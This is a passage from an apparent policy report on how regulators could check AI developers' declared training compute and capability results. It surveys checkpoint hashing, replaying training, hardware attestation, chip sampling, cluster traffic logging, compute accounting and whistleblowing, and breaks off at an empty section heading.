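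Storage is a bigger problem. Donaghy and colleagues kept 10 bytes for each parameter, two for the weight and eight for the two running averages that the training software uses to adjust it. At that rate, one checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, and 1,500 checkpoints take up 1.5 petabytes.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of this by working in batches: the developer commits a batch of checkpoints, the regulator draws some of them, and the developer deletes the rest. With daily draws, the invented developer would hold about 50 terabytes at a time, plus the checkpoints already drawn. The developer must not be able to predict later draws from earlier ones, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each stretch of training independently with a fixed probability. They haven't yet built the system for recording the commitments, and they made all the draws at the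 start of each run instead of batch by batch.

#### Cheaper tests, and why they don't suffice here

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that take little enough compute to run on every stretch of training. They found that just after a model trains on a text, its loss on that text is lower than on comparable text it hasn't trained on, and that the gap fades as training continues. A checker can therefore take 1% of the data that the developer says it used in a stretch and test the next checkpoint for this gap.

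This and the related tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training itself. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

These tests are good at showing that a model really trained on the data its developer lists, and they can expose a developer that exaggerates its run. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold usually worries instead that the developer trained on more than it declared. In GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one stretch of training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data in the form of computer code. The memory test missed both additions because the checker can't test data it doesn't know about. Re-running the stretch revealed both.

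The checker still has to re-run the right stretches. If the developer spread the extra data over most of the run, almost any random sample of stretches would reveal it. If the developer put it into a few stretches, the weights would move unusually far there, so the checker would know where to look. Choi and colleagues admit that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection. This gap is serious when searching for a deliberately planted flaw, but less serious when checking compute, because a developer that declares 9.0 × 10^24 operations when the true total is at least 10^25 has to hide at least a tenth of its work.

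#### False transcripts and the replies

Researchers have produced false training transcripts that passed the checks in early schemes. Jia and colleagues had mainly assumed an opponent who wanted to use less computation than honest training would take. But a developer reporting to a regulator has already paid for its run and can spend more to hide part of it, so Choi and colleagues aimed to stop any opponent with realistic computing power.

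Their main defence is to stop the developer from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of the whole dataset and one number of its own choosing, and the seed determines both. Changing a single item in the dataset changes the order completely. The regulator can repeat the calculation and confirm that the run began from random weights. This is much stronger evidence than a first loss near 11.8, which a developer could type into a log.

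Choi and colleagues say that their methods caught every published attack that could work at scale, but they call the methods heuristics rather than proofs and expect others to find new attacks. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test their scheme against forgers who design a record to pass it.

The seed can't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data as it goes and nobody can hash that data beforehand. This leaves a large gap in checking a declared compute total, since reinforcement learning has grown faster than any other stage and is the easiest for developers to leave out. The Commission also counts the compute that another model used to generate synthetic data, but a transcript doesn't show this because it covers only the work that changed the weights.

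### Why chips don't repeat a calculation exactly

Re-running is harder because chips do not all return the same answer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two NVIDIA chips returning different results for the same calculation. Multiplying the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) pair by pair and adding the products should give 0.002. The A100 returns 0.0020, but the L40S returns 0. When a chip adds 0.001 to 65504, the 0.001 is lost to rounding. Cancelling the two large numbers first avoids this.

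Chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero and in how they generate random numbers. In a large run, thousands of chips combine their results over a network, and the order in which they do this can vary too. These small differences build up, so two honest runs of the same program can end with different weights.

#### Accepting a small difference

The simplest approach is to compare short stretches of training and accept results that are close enough. Nguyen and colleagues set the error limit by re-running parts of their own run and allowing ten times the largest error they saw. For an image classifier, the limit ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights had moved during the stretch.

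A limit of 84% is too loose to be much use, and one partly invented stretch passed because of a loose limit. The checker also rejected 3% of the honest runs of that classifier. The problem may be smaller for language models, where Choi and colleagues could tell a stretch with 5% extra data from an honest one.

#### Making every chip agree

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn instead removed the differences with software that makes every chip add in the same order, round in the same way, and treat numbers near zero as the least capable chip would. The software calculates each random number from the seed and its position in a fixed sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. They also fixed the order of the training data and the order in which machines combine their results.

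With this software they trained a model of 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s over 29.5 days. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. An auditor can replay any step on a single machine, doing the work of the 48 chips one after another, and should get exactly the published hash. The machine can be an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, so the auditor doesn't need the developer's hardware. The comparison needs no tolerance, and even a tiny undeclared addition would change the hash. The engineers had to restart the run several times, and they confirmed each restart by comparing the hashes of the steps they repeated.

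The software ran about five times slower than standard training software on all 48 chips, and almost seven times slower on eight chips. The gap was smaller on the larger cluster partly because its slow network held back the standard software more, so the slowdown on a frontier cluster with a fast network might be closer to the eight-chip figure. At a fifth of the speed, the hypothetical 30-day run would take 150 days on the same chips, and the rental bill would rise from $13 million to about $65 million. Few developers would accept that delay and expense to reassure a regulator.

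The run is also far smaller than the runs the laws cover. By the simple formula, it took about 4 × 10^21 operations, and the EU threshold is roughly 2,600 times higher.

#### Imitating the developer's chip

Badash and colleagues make the checker's computer imitate the chip, without changing the developer's software. They ran carefully chosen calculations on NVIDIA chips to work out the order of the additions, the precision of the intermediate results and the points at which the hardware rounds. Then they wrote a program that does the arithmetic the same way on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the chips' results exactly in every test, across three chip generations and three number formats.

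This approach is the most attractive for a regulator because the developer only has to say which chip it used. But the largest test multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and a replay of training would also have to reproduce the other operations in each training step and the order in which the machines combined their results. Alternatively, the developer could store its rounding decisions for the checker to copy, though Badash and colleagues say this takes a lot of storage.

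### Where the re-running takes place

A regulator that re-runs a stretch of training needs the weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable files. Choi et al. and Shavit propose re-running it on a cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from any network. Until then, the regulator holds only hashes of the files, and the developer brings the files that match those hashes to the cluster.

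*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a facility "a tall order". The paper is about rival governments, such as the United States and China, each trying to cheat with the resources of a state. An agency checking a company in its own market has an easier task, because the company must deal with the agency anyway and the agency already receives trade secrets in confidence. The Commission is building secure environments to test models, but repeating training steps takes far more chips than asking a model questions.

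Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the regulator to use fewer chips. The regulator picks a stretch of the training run, and the developer re-runs it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The regulator then picks one of those shorter stretches, and they repeat the process until the remaining stretch is small enough for the regulator to re-run itself.

### Attestation by the chips

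Another approach is to have the hardware produce evidence about the run, so that the regulator never handles the files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature. It can then produce a signed report of what it is running, called an attestation, and a secure area of the machine's main processor verifies the report. The chip also shields the code and data inside it from the machine's owner.

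To check a compute total, a regulator would first inspect a training program that counts its tokens and hashes its checkpoints. During the run, the chips would attest that they were running exactly that program. The regulator would need the program and the attestations, but not the training data or the model weights.

Existing systems do parts of this. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert, which uses a security chip to tie the training settings, the hashes of the data and the finished weights together in one proof. AICert supports only fine-tuning in a fixed software environment and records little of what happens during the run. Atlas uses a secure mode of Intel processors to log training steps in a ledger that nobody can alter.

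The main obstacle is scale. Ansari reports that secure modes on GPUs don't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, so they can't be used for any large training run. His source, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), adds that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would support such jobs, so newer chips may already have removed this limit.

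Cloud companies sell these secure modes to customers who don't want the owner of the machine to see their data. A further difficulty is that a regulator would be relying on them against an owner who has the machine in its own building and can take it apart. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on Intel's older secure mode, SGX, and rates attestation of training as needing more research before regulators can rely on it.

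#### A meter beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware for this purpose. A second processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases the processor's secret keys if anyone tries to open it. It would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, and the processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single statement, such as that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations. The regulator would learn whether the total was above or below the threshold, but not the exact figure.

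Metering operations on the chip itself would match the legal question more closely than any other method, but nobody can use it yet. H100s contain counters for operations, but according to Ansari, NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and the software that controls the chip can access them. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

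A meter would also need rules about what to count. The raw total includes calculations repeated to save memory, which the Commission leaves out, so a meter that counted them would wrongly put some models above the threshold.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. For training, the developer would send the regulator hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the finished model, along with a proof that a known program, run for a stated number of steps on that dataset and those starting weights, produces that model. The regulator would check the proof on an ordinary computer. It would learn the number and size of the steps, and so the compute, but nothing about the data or the weights. It wouldn't need to trust a chip maker or build a sealed facility.

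Producing a proof takes the developer far more work than the calculation itself. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs in 2023, and Ansari repeated that judgment in April 2026. Choi and colleagues considered the wider family of cryptographic methods for checking someone else's computation to be impractically slow.

Rounding is a problem here too. Badash and colleagues point out that these methods require a calculation that gives the same result every time, and ordinary training doesn't do that. Exact arithmetic of the kind Donaghy and colleagues developed could make the results repeatable, but it would slow training, and producing the proof would add further computation.

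### What a regulator can use now

| Method | Largest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes sent during training | 1.61 billion parameters | a rule or agreement that requires them |
| Records signed by a training platform | small classification and regression models | an independent operator, support for developers' own code |
| Memory tests on checkpoints | 1 billion parameters | a way to detect undeclared data |
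| Re-running stretches, with a tolerance | 124 million parameters | trials on large models, a secure place to run them |
| Exact replay | 1.61 billion parameters | training software that isn't several times slower |

Hashes are the obvious place to start because they need no new hardware and reveal no secrets. The Commission may not be able to order them, because Article 91 concerns information needed to assess whether a provider complies, and a daily hash would be a new duty that isn't in the Act. The Code of Practice could include them, since its signatories already promise to keep their documentation for ten years. Developers just below the threshold would have the least reason to volunteer, though a regulator would most want their records hashed.

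Inspections can make up for much of the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out, and Ansari rates physical inspection, cloud billing records and power monitoring as usable today. An inspector who can enter a data centre, read the meter and watch an engineer open the scheduler's records needs cryptography less. But Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power to inspect premises, so it lacks the simplest substitute for that technology. The verifiers that California's November report proposes could check more, because they would be present during training.

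Re-running is close to usable. Choi and colleagues note that developers already save checkpoints during large runs. A developer would also have to keep the random seeds and the order of the data, and the regulator would have to rent chips or sit with the developer's engineers during the re-run. A determined government could exploit gaps in these methods, but a company would find it harder. The engineers who worked on the run would have to keep quiet about a falsified transcript, and the company would risk a fine for misleading the Commission. Ansari argues that hardware should have to show signs of tampering rather than be impossible to tamper with, and the same standard seems reasonable for records.

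Most of the remaining work is to test re-running in practice. A willing developer and a regulator could do this on a model of a few tens of billions of parameters without any new law. They would have to agree on the test before training began, so that the developer keeps the seeds and checkpoints, which nobody can reconstruct once they are deleted.

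## Finding training runs that were never declared

A complete and genuine record of one training run gives a regulator no information about a second run that the developer did not declare. To look for undeclared runs, the regulator has to start from the chips and find out what all of them were doing.

An undeclared training run could be on machines the regulator knows about or on machines it doesn't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems, because even a perfect check of known clusters would miss a hidden one. They also point out that small amounts of undeclared compute in both places could add up to one large run, so a regulator should look for runs somewhat smaller than the ones it cares about.

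Their paper is about treaties between rival states. A regulator dealing with a company faces a weaker opponent, but current laws also give it less information, because none of them requires a full list of training runs. The EU rules require information about models on the market, and California's require it about models that a developer has released or, if the developer is large, uses internally. A company can therefore lawfully train a large research model without telling either regulator. To check whether a company's list of runs was complete, a regulator would first need a register of everything the company's chips did. The Commission could ask for one under Article 91, but it would have to argue that it needs the whole register to assess compliance, which would be difficult without a specific suspicion.

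### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the work a cluster could have done to the work its owner declares. If the declared work uses nearly all the capacity, the cluster could not also have done another large run.

A company with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, which at 35% utilisation is about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If its register explains 95% of that, the remaining 5% is enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold.

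| H100s, over 90 days at 35% | Total FLOP | Room left if 5% is unexplained | Share to explain to rule out a 10^25 run | Share to explain to rule out a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 63% | none, the cluster is too small |
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 96.3% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 99.6% | 96.3% |

Few companies could account for 96% of their chip-hours, let alone 99.6%. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a single well-organised job, lost almost a tenth of its time to interruptions. An honest company would do well to leave only 5% unexplained, so the regulator could not treat a gap of that size as evidence of an undeclared run.

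The utilisation figure can matter more than the unexplained share. If the company declares 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, it has accounted for all the computation its chips would have performed at 35% utilisation. But if the chips averaged 41%, as Meta's did while training, they performed 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP, and 4.6 × 10^25 is missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to deal with this.

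The regulator can use electricity meters to count the chip-hours a company used, then calculate how many the declared work would have needed at the best utilisation achieved on similar jobs. A hidden run would make the declared work look unusually slow, but so would mediocre engineering. If the regulator assumes 41% utilisation and an honest company manages 35%, about 15% of the company's chip-hours appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator could help the company reach the assumed efficiency, though a commercial laboratory seems unlikely to welcome that.

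The regulator can also estimate operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips use by the operations they perform per unit of energy. The operations per unit of energy vary with the type of calculation, the temperature and the wear on the hardware. Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. On the 100,000-chip cluster, a 2% difference is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. The chips also use electricity to repeat calculations when the software does this to save memory, and a correct EU declaration leaves out the repeated calculations. If a run repeated the same share of its calculations as the runs in the *Deep Ignorance* study, the declaration would omit 28% of its operations.

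Finally, the regulator can compare observed power use and network traffic with what the declared jobs should produce, and ask about any chip-hours that don't fit. This requires a reliable way to recognise different kinds of work from those signals alone.

All three methods assume that nobody has tampered with the meters and that the declared jobs really took place, which the regulator would have to confirm by re-running parts of them. They also require the company to account for the computing it uses to answer customers' requests, which may take up much of a cluster's time. Checking that work requires keeping the requests, which some AI companies promise certain customers they won't do. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing the data, and they suggest keeping the data for only a few days or keeping only a random sample.

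Metering chip-hours is feasible now. Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of devices, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible utilisation as an open research problem, and they think accounting from outside the chips suits cases where a fairly small undeclared share of compute would be tolerable. This method would therefore suit a search for a 10^26 run in a cluster of 100,000 chips, but not for a 10^25 run.

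### Sampling chips

A regulator can pick a few chips at random and demand a full explanation of what each was used for, rather than a rough account of every chip-hour. Suppose 10% of a company's chips worked on a hidden run, and that examining any of those chips would reveal it. Checking 44 chips would find the run about 99% of the time, because the chance that all 44 miss it is 0.9^44, or just under 1%. The number of checks needed is nearly the same for 10,000 chips as for a million, because it depends mainly on the share of chips involved in the run.

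The condition that every sampled chip would reveal the run is hard to meet, because chips don't normally keep a record of past calculations. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that a chip's built-in software create one. At random moments, the software would briefly pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the owner's storage, and save a hash of that copy. An inspector who later examined the chip would read the hash, and the owner would have to produce matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them.

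With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one, so the number of samples needed rises from 44 to 47. Shavit calculates how many samples give a 90% chance of finding each large run within 30 days of its end. A run of about 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 chips takes 771 samples a year, or about 64 a month, and a run of 1.3 × 10^26 takes 60 a year. He assumes that the hidden run uses every chip at full speed and so needs as few chips as possible. A real run at 35% utilisation would need about three times as many and would be easier to find. Spreading the run over more months hardly helps the owner, because the inspector draws a new sample each month.

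A snapshot from early in the run shows only a model that is still below the threshold. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs at least twice the size used in the calculation, so a regulator that wants to find runs of 10^25 FLOP has to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the calculation.

He also estimates the staff needed to search the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate dates from 2023 and may now be too low, because the supply of AI chips has grown greatly since.

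The scheme depends on firmware that chip makers would have to write, sign and protect against tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat such protection, so Shavit wants inspectors to physically examine the chips for damage, on site or at a neutral facility. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily recognise. He would therefore let owners exempt some chips at first, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

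A cruder version needs no new firmware. In the example of 100,000 chips over 90 days, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes up 3.7% of the chip-hours. A regulator could draw 122 chip-hours at random from the quarter and ask the company which job was running during each one and where that job appears in its register. If the records are honest, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 122 falls within the hidden run. But the records come from the company, so they would be much stronger evidence if the company had sent hashes of them every day or if a cloud provider held its own copy.

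### Recording a cluster's traffic

A developer gains little from a hidden training run if it can't get the results out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. A device on every cable would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the regulator, while the developer would keep the data. The regulator could later pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility and show there that its declared work produces the same results.

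If the developer has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Much of the design is meant to assure the developer that the device sends out only hashes, and the regulator that nobody has hidden messages in the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment. The device also overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could fill freely, and evens out the timing. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust.

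This method fits the EU rules fairly well, because the main duties begin when a model reaches the market. If a company sold access to an undeclared model, the model's answers would pass through the device, and the company would have to explain them using a model it had declared. The method is much weaker for models that a company trains and uses inside the same cluster, for example to speed up its own research, and regulators already know least about those models.

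Some information can still leak out. AI chips don't always give identical results, so it isn't yet possible to check every answer exactly, and a developer could hide information in the small differences that the check tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips that only answers requests could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They expect the leak to shrink as developers adopt software that makes answers exactly repeatable.

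Nobody has yet tested the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design relies on inspectors watching the site closely enough to rule out any other connection, and on the developer storing the traffic for as long as the rules require. It doesn't address clusters unknown to the regulator.

### Telling training from other work

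A regulator may only need to know whether some chips were training a model at all. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. This involves far more data than the text of customers' requests. Training also tends to keep chips busier. As an illustration, Scher and Thiergart use 40% utilisation for training and 20% for answering requests. Power meters and network monitors can therefore give some idea of what a cluster is doing without access to code, data or weights.

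Researchers have classified computing jobs this way with good results, but in those studies nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training if it accepted slower progress. They propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so they can confirm what a job is and record its pattern of power use and traffic. The inspectors would later check from outside that the chips still show that pattern. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years, though they don't yet know how much the pattern varies between similar jobs.

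Baker and colleagues regard this kind of classification as a supplement, because it's too coarse to show which model a job belonged to. But if a company says that a block of 20,000 chips spent the quarter answering customers' queries, and the classification shows that they exchanged data the way chips do in training, the regulator has good reason to ask for the scheduler's records.

The approach is least useful for reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, because both involve generating large amounts of text, which looks much like answering customers' requests. These stages are also the easiest to leave out of a declaration.

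### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart also suggest setting up part of a cluster so that a large training run there would be impractical. The owner would divide the chips in that part into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group but only about one megabit per second between a group and anything outside it. One group of 128 H100s at 35% utilisation would need about seven years to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself.

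The limit relies on training needing far more communication than answering requests. Copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B that train together in the ordinary way exchange about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. Serving the same model takes about 85 kilobytes a second per group of chips, roughly 1.5 million times less. Newer methods let distant groups train together with much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined developer could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. They set their limit at about a hundredth of that, but call it an example and say an actual limit would need input from developers.

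The restriction has drawbacks. Loading a model of that size over such a slow link would take about 75 days, so the owner would need a switch that allows full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might not fit within the limit. Inspectors or cameras would have to confirm that nobody had changed the cables. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment could do this within two years.

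This limit was designed for a treaty that bans large runs. The EU and the American states allow such runs and only attach duties to them, so a rule that slowed every cluster would be disproportionate. But a company could voluntarily accept the limit on chips that only serve customers, to reduce the amount of computing it has to account for. If 60,000 of its 100,000 chips were in restricted groups, the other 40,000 could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If 5% of that were unexplained, the gap would be 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The restricted chips could still generate training data for another model, so the company would have to keep records of that.

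### Chips that nobody has declared

All these checks start from a list of clusters. The American order of 2023 would have supplied part of that list through its separate duty to report large clusters, but none of the EU or state duties described so far requires one. The order's duty also applied only above about 100,000 H100s, though a data centre with 5,000 H100s at 35% utilisation reaches 10^25 FLOP in 67 days.

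A chip registry would record each AI chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a developer can spread a run over many buildings. Satellite pictures show large construction projects but don't reliably show whether a data centre is for AI.

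Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and checking serial numbers in known data centres in less than a year, but that remote checks would take two to four years. In a remote check, servers in known places would send a signal to a chip and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and it isn't clear that current chips protect such keys well enough. The tamper-proof processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could also report a chip's approximate location, and could prevent it from working in the wrong place. Chips already sold are the main difficulty, and Baker and colleagues expect inspectors could trace many of them but perhaps not all.

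Even a good registry would leave three gaps.

- *Several sites.* One company may train a model in several places, none of which looks large enough to matter. A regulator has to add up the company's chips across all of them.
- *Several firms.* Companies may each contribute a small part of a run, and each part could fit within the unexplained share of that company's own account. Shavit suggests treating all owners as if they were one, which takes many more samples.
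- *Foreign clusters.* The EU duties apply wherever a company trained its model, but the Commission can't enter a data centre abroad, and a state regulator has even less reach. A company may also have ordinary reasons to train abroad, such as cheap electricity, so the location alone isn't suspicious.

Financial records are of limited help. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation costs about $12.5 million, which would stand out in the accounts of a start-up but not in those of a company that spends billions on computing. Suppliers' sales records are more useful. If a manufacturer has delivered 150,000 chips to a company that declares 100,000, the regulator can ask about the other 50,000.

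### People who could report a run

#### Cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud company knows who rented them, how many and for how long. As Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required, the Commerce Department published a proposal in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

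The proposal was based partly on a January 2021 order about foreign customers' identities and partly on the 2023 order, which added the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI part. The department appears never to have issued a final rule.

The reports would have helped find foreign runs on American machines, but they wouldn't have covered American customers, developers that own their data centres, or clouds run by foreign companies. Cloud companies also can't normally see what their customers are computing, so they would often have had to guess whether a job was training. It would be easier to apply a rule that made them report any customer, foreign or not, that rents more than a set number of chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours and 10^26 takes about 80 million. If every cloud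 company reported to the same regulator, the regulator could also add up what one customer had rented from several of them.

#### Employees

Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many others who would know about a large run. Technicians, security guards, finance staff and suppliers' employees could all notice that a supposedly idle cluster is in use. If a tip includes the cluster and the month, the regulator can ask for the records of one booking instead of an account of every chip the company owns.

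Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they are unsure how well they work. A company can restrict knowledge of a run to a small, loyal group, and this becomes easier as AI systems do more of the engineering. They suggest sending relevant employees to regular private meetings with the regulator, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. They also suggest paying for information that leads to a penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and awarded about $600 million in 2023.

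SB 53 offers no such reward, and its whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation.

The larger problem is that an employee who knows of an undeclared run may have no violation to report. SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce training runs, so disclosing one reveals a violation only if the company also failed to do something the law requires, such as publishing a report when it released the model. Before release, the employee would have to show instead that the run poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is much harder than showing that it exists.

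## Checking what a developer says about capabilities

An employee who wants to show that an undeclared model is dangerous needs evidence of what it can do, which the size of the training run doesn't provide. Regulators have the same difficulty with declared models, because nearly all the information they receive about capabilities comes from the developer, and training records can confirm only part of it.

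### What each regime collects

| Regime | Capability information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical file, systemic-risk models | evaluation methods and results, a description of any adversarial testing | AI Office, on request |
| EU technical file, other general-purpose models | no test results required | AI Office, on request |
| EU notification that contests the classification | benchmark results, or forecasts of them | Commission |
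| US order of 2023, now revoked | results of any red-teaming the company had done | federal government |
| California release report, large developers | summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators | public |
| California summaries on internal use, large developers | assessments of the risk from models used inside the company | Office of Emergency Services |

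Most of these filings are required only if the developer's compute total is high enough, so an undercount can hide a model's test results as well as its size.

A developer may also want to show different results to different readers. A provider that asks the European Commission to remove its model from the systemic-risk class will want to show low benchmark scores. A weak model will score low even when tested properly, but a strong one will also score low if the developer gives it few attempts, no tools and little time to reason. The same company will want high scores in its advertising, so an official should compare the advertised scores with those sent to the Commission.

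### Matching a test to a checkpoint

A test result describes one checkpoint under one set of conditions. Suppose the developer in the 45-day case tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs the test at step 1,200,000, six days before pretraining ends, and finds nothing alarming. It then finishes pretraining, does four days of reinforcement learning and releases the model. The reported result is true, but 29% of the model's compute came after the test. That share is also a poor guide to how much the model learned afterwards, because a short stage of post-training can add more practical skill than a long stretch of pretraining.

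Neither Annex XI nor California's SB 53 requires the developer to name the checkpoint it tested. Training records can usually identify it. The training log gives the step and time of each checkpoint, and the scheduler's records show when the test job ran and which training jobs followed it. If the developer sent the regulator hashes of its checkpoints during training, it can include the tested checkpoint's hash in its test report, and the regulator can check for a match.

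It is harder to show that the tested model is the one on sale. Developers often convert the weights to a shorter number format so that the model runs faster. The converted file has a different hash even though nobody has trained the model further, so the developer would have to repeat the conversion for the regulator. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights to itself and can replace the model behind the same name at any time. The regulator could send identical prompts to the tested checkpoint and the public service, then compare the probabilities each gives the next token. The comparison works only if the developer reveals those probabilities and switches off any filters or hidden instructions in the public version.

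A developer might also misreport the test itself. The regulator can ask for the prompts, answers and scores, and re-mark a random sample of the answers. It can also run the recorded answers through the checkpoint to see what probability the model assigns to each token. Answers from a different model, or answers written by hand, would usually contain more low-probability tokens. This is a statistical check, so it wouldn't expose a single altered answer.

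For each result, a checker could ask:

- Which checkpoint did the developer test, and does its hash match one sent during training?
- What training came afterwards, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging with other models?
- Can the developer trace the released weights back to the tested checkpoint?
- Did it test with the safeguards on or off?
- How many attempts, which tools and how much computing did it allow for each question?
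- How many rounds of testing do the scheduler's records show, and how many did the developer report?
- Do the scores agree with those it has given to customers?

### Comparing the loss with a scaling law

The training log also records the loss, which a regulator can compare with the loss that the declared compute should have produced. This comparison uses a scaling law, a formula that developers fit to a series of small runs so that they can predict a large one. A common form is:

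loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that more computing can't remove, because some text is unpredictable. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model's design, its data and the training method, so one company's formula doesn't apply to another company's models.

Suppose a developer's small runs ended with a loss of 1.40 at 10^22 operations, 1.16 at 10^23 and 0.992 at 10^24. The second tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by 70% as much as the first. If that pattern continues, the loss approaches a floor of 0.60, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.879 for a run of 9.0 × 10^24 operations and 0.862 for one of 1.35 × 10^25. A developer that used 1.35 × 10^25 operations but declared only two-thirds of them would therefore have a loss about 0.017 lower than its declaration implies.

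That difference is within the error of the fit. If the largest of the small runs had ended at a loss of 0.997 instead of 0.992, the prediction for 9.0 × 10^24 operations would change by about 0.012. The developer may also have found a better method since the small runs. A method that gets 1.5 times as much from each operation would produce the same loss of 0.862 with no hidden compute.

| Loss compared with the formula | Possible explanations |
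|---|---|
| lower | undeclared compute, a better method or better data, a start from trained weights, test text that also appeared in the training data |
| higher | poorer data, unstable training, a compute figure that includes wasted work, an exaggerated run |
| a sudden drop partway through | a lower learning rate, a change of data, a switch to a different checkpoint |

The developer could remove much of the doubt about methods by repeating the small runs with its final design and data. Runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations would add only about 1% to the compute of the main run, though the formula would have to extrapolate further. Even so, I expect the comparison to catch a run several times larger than declared and to miss one 10% larger.

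### OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's reply

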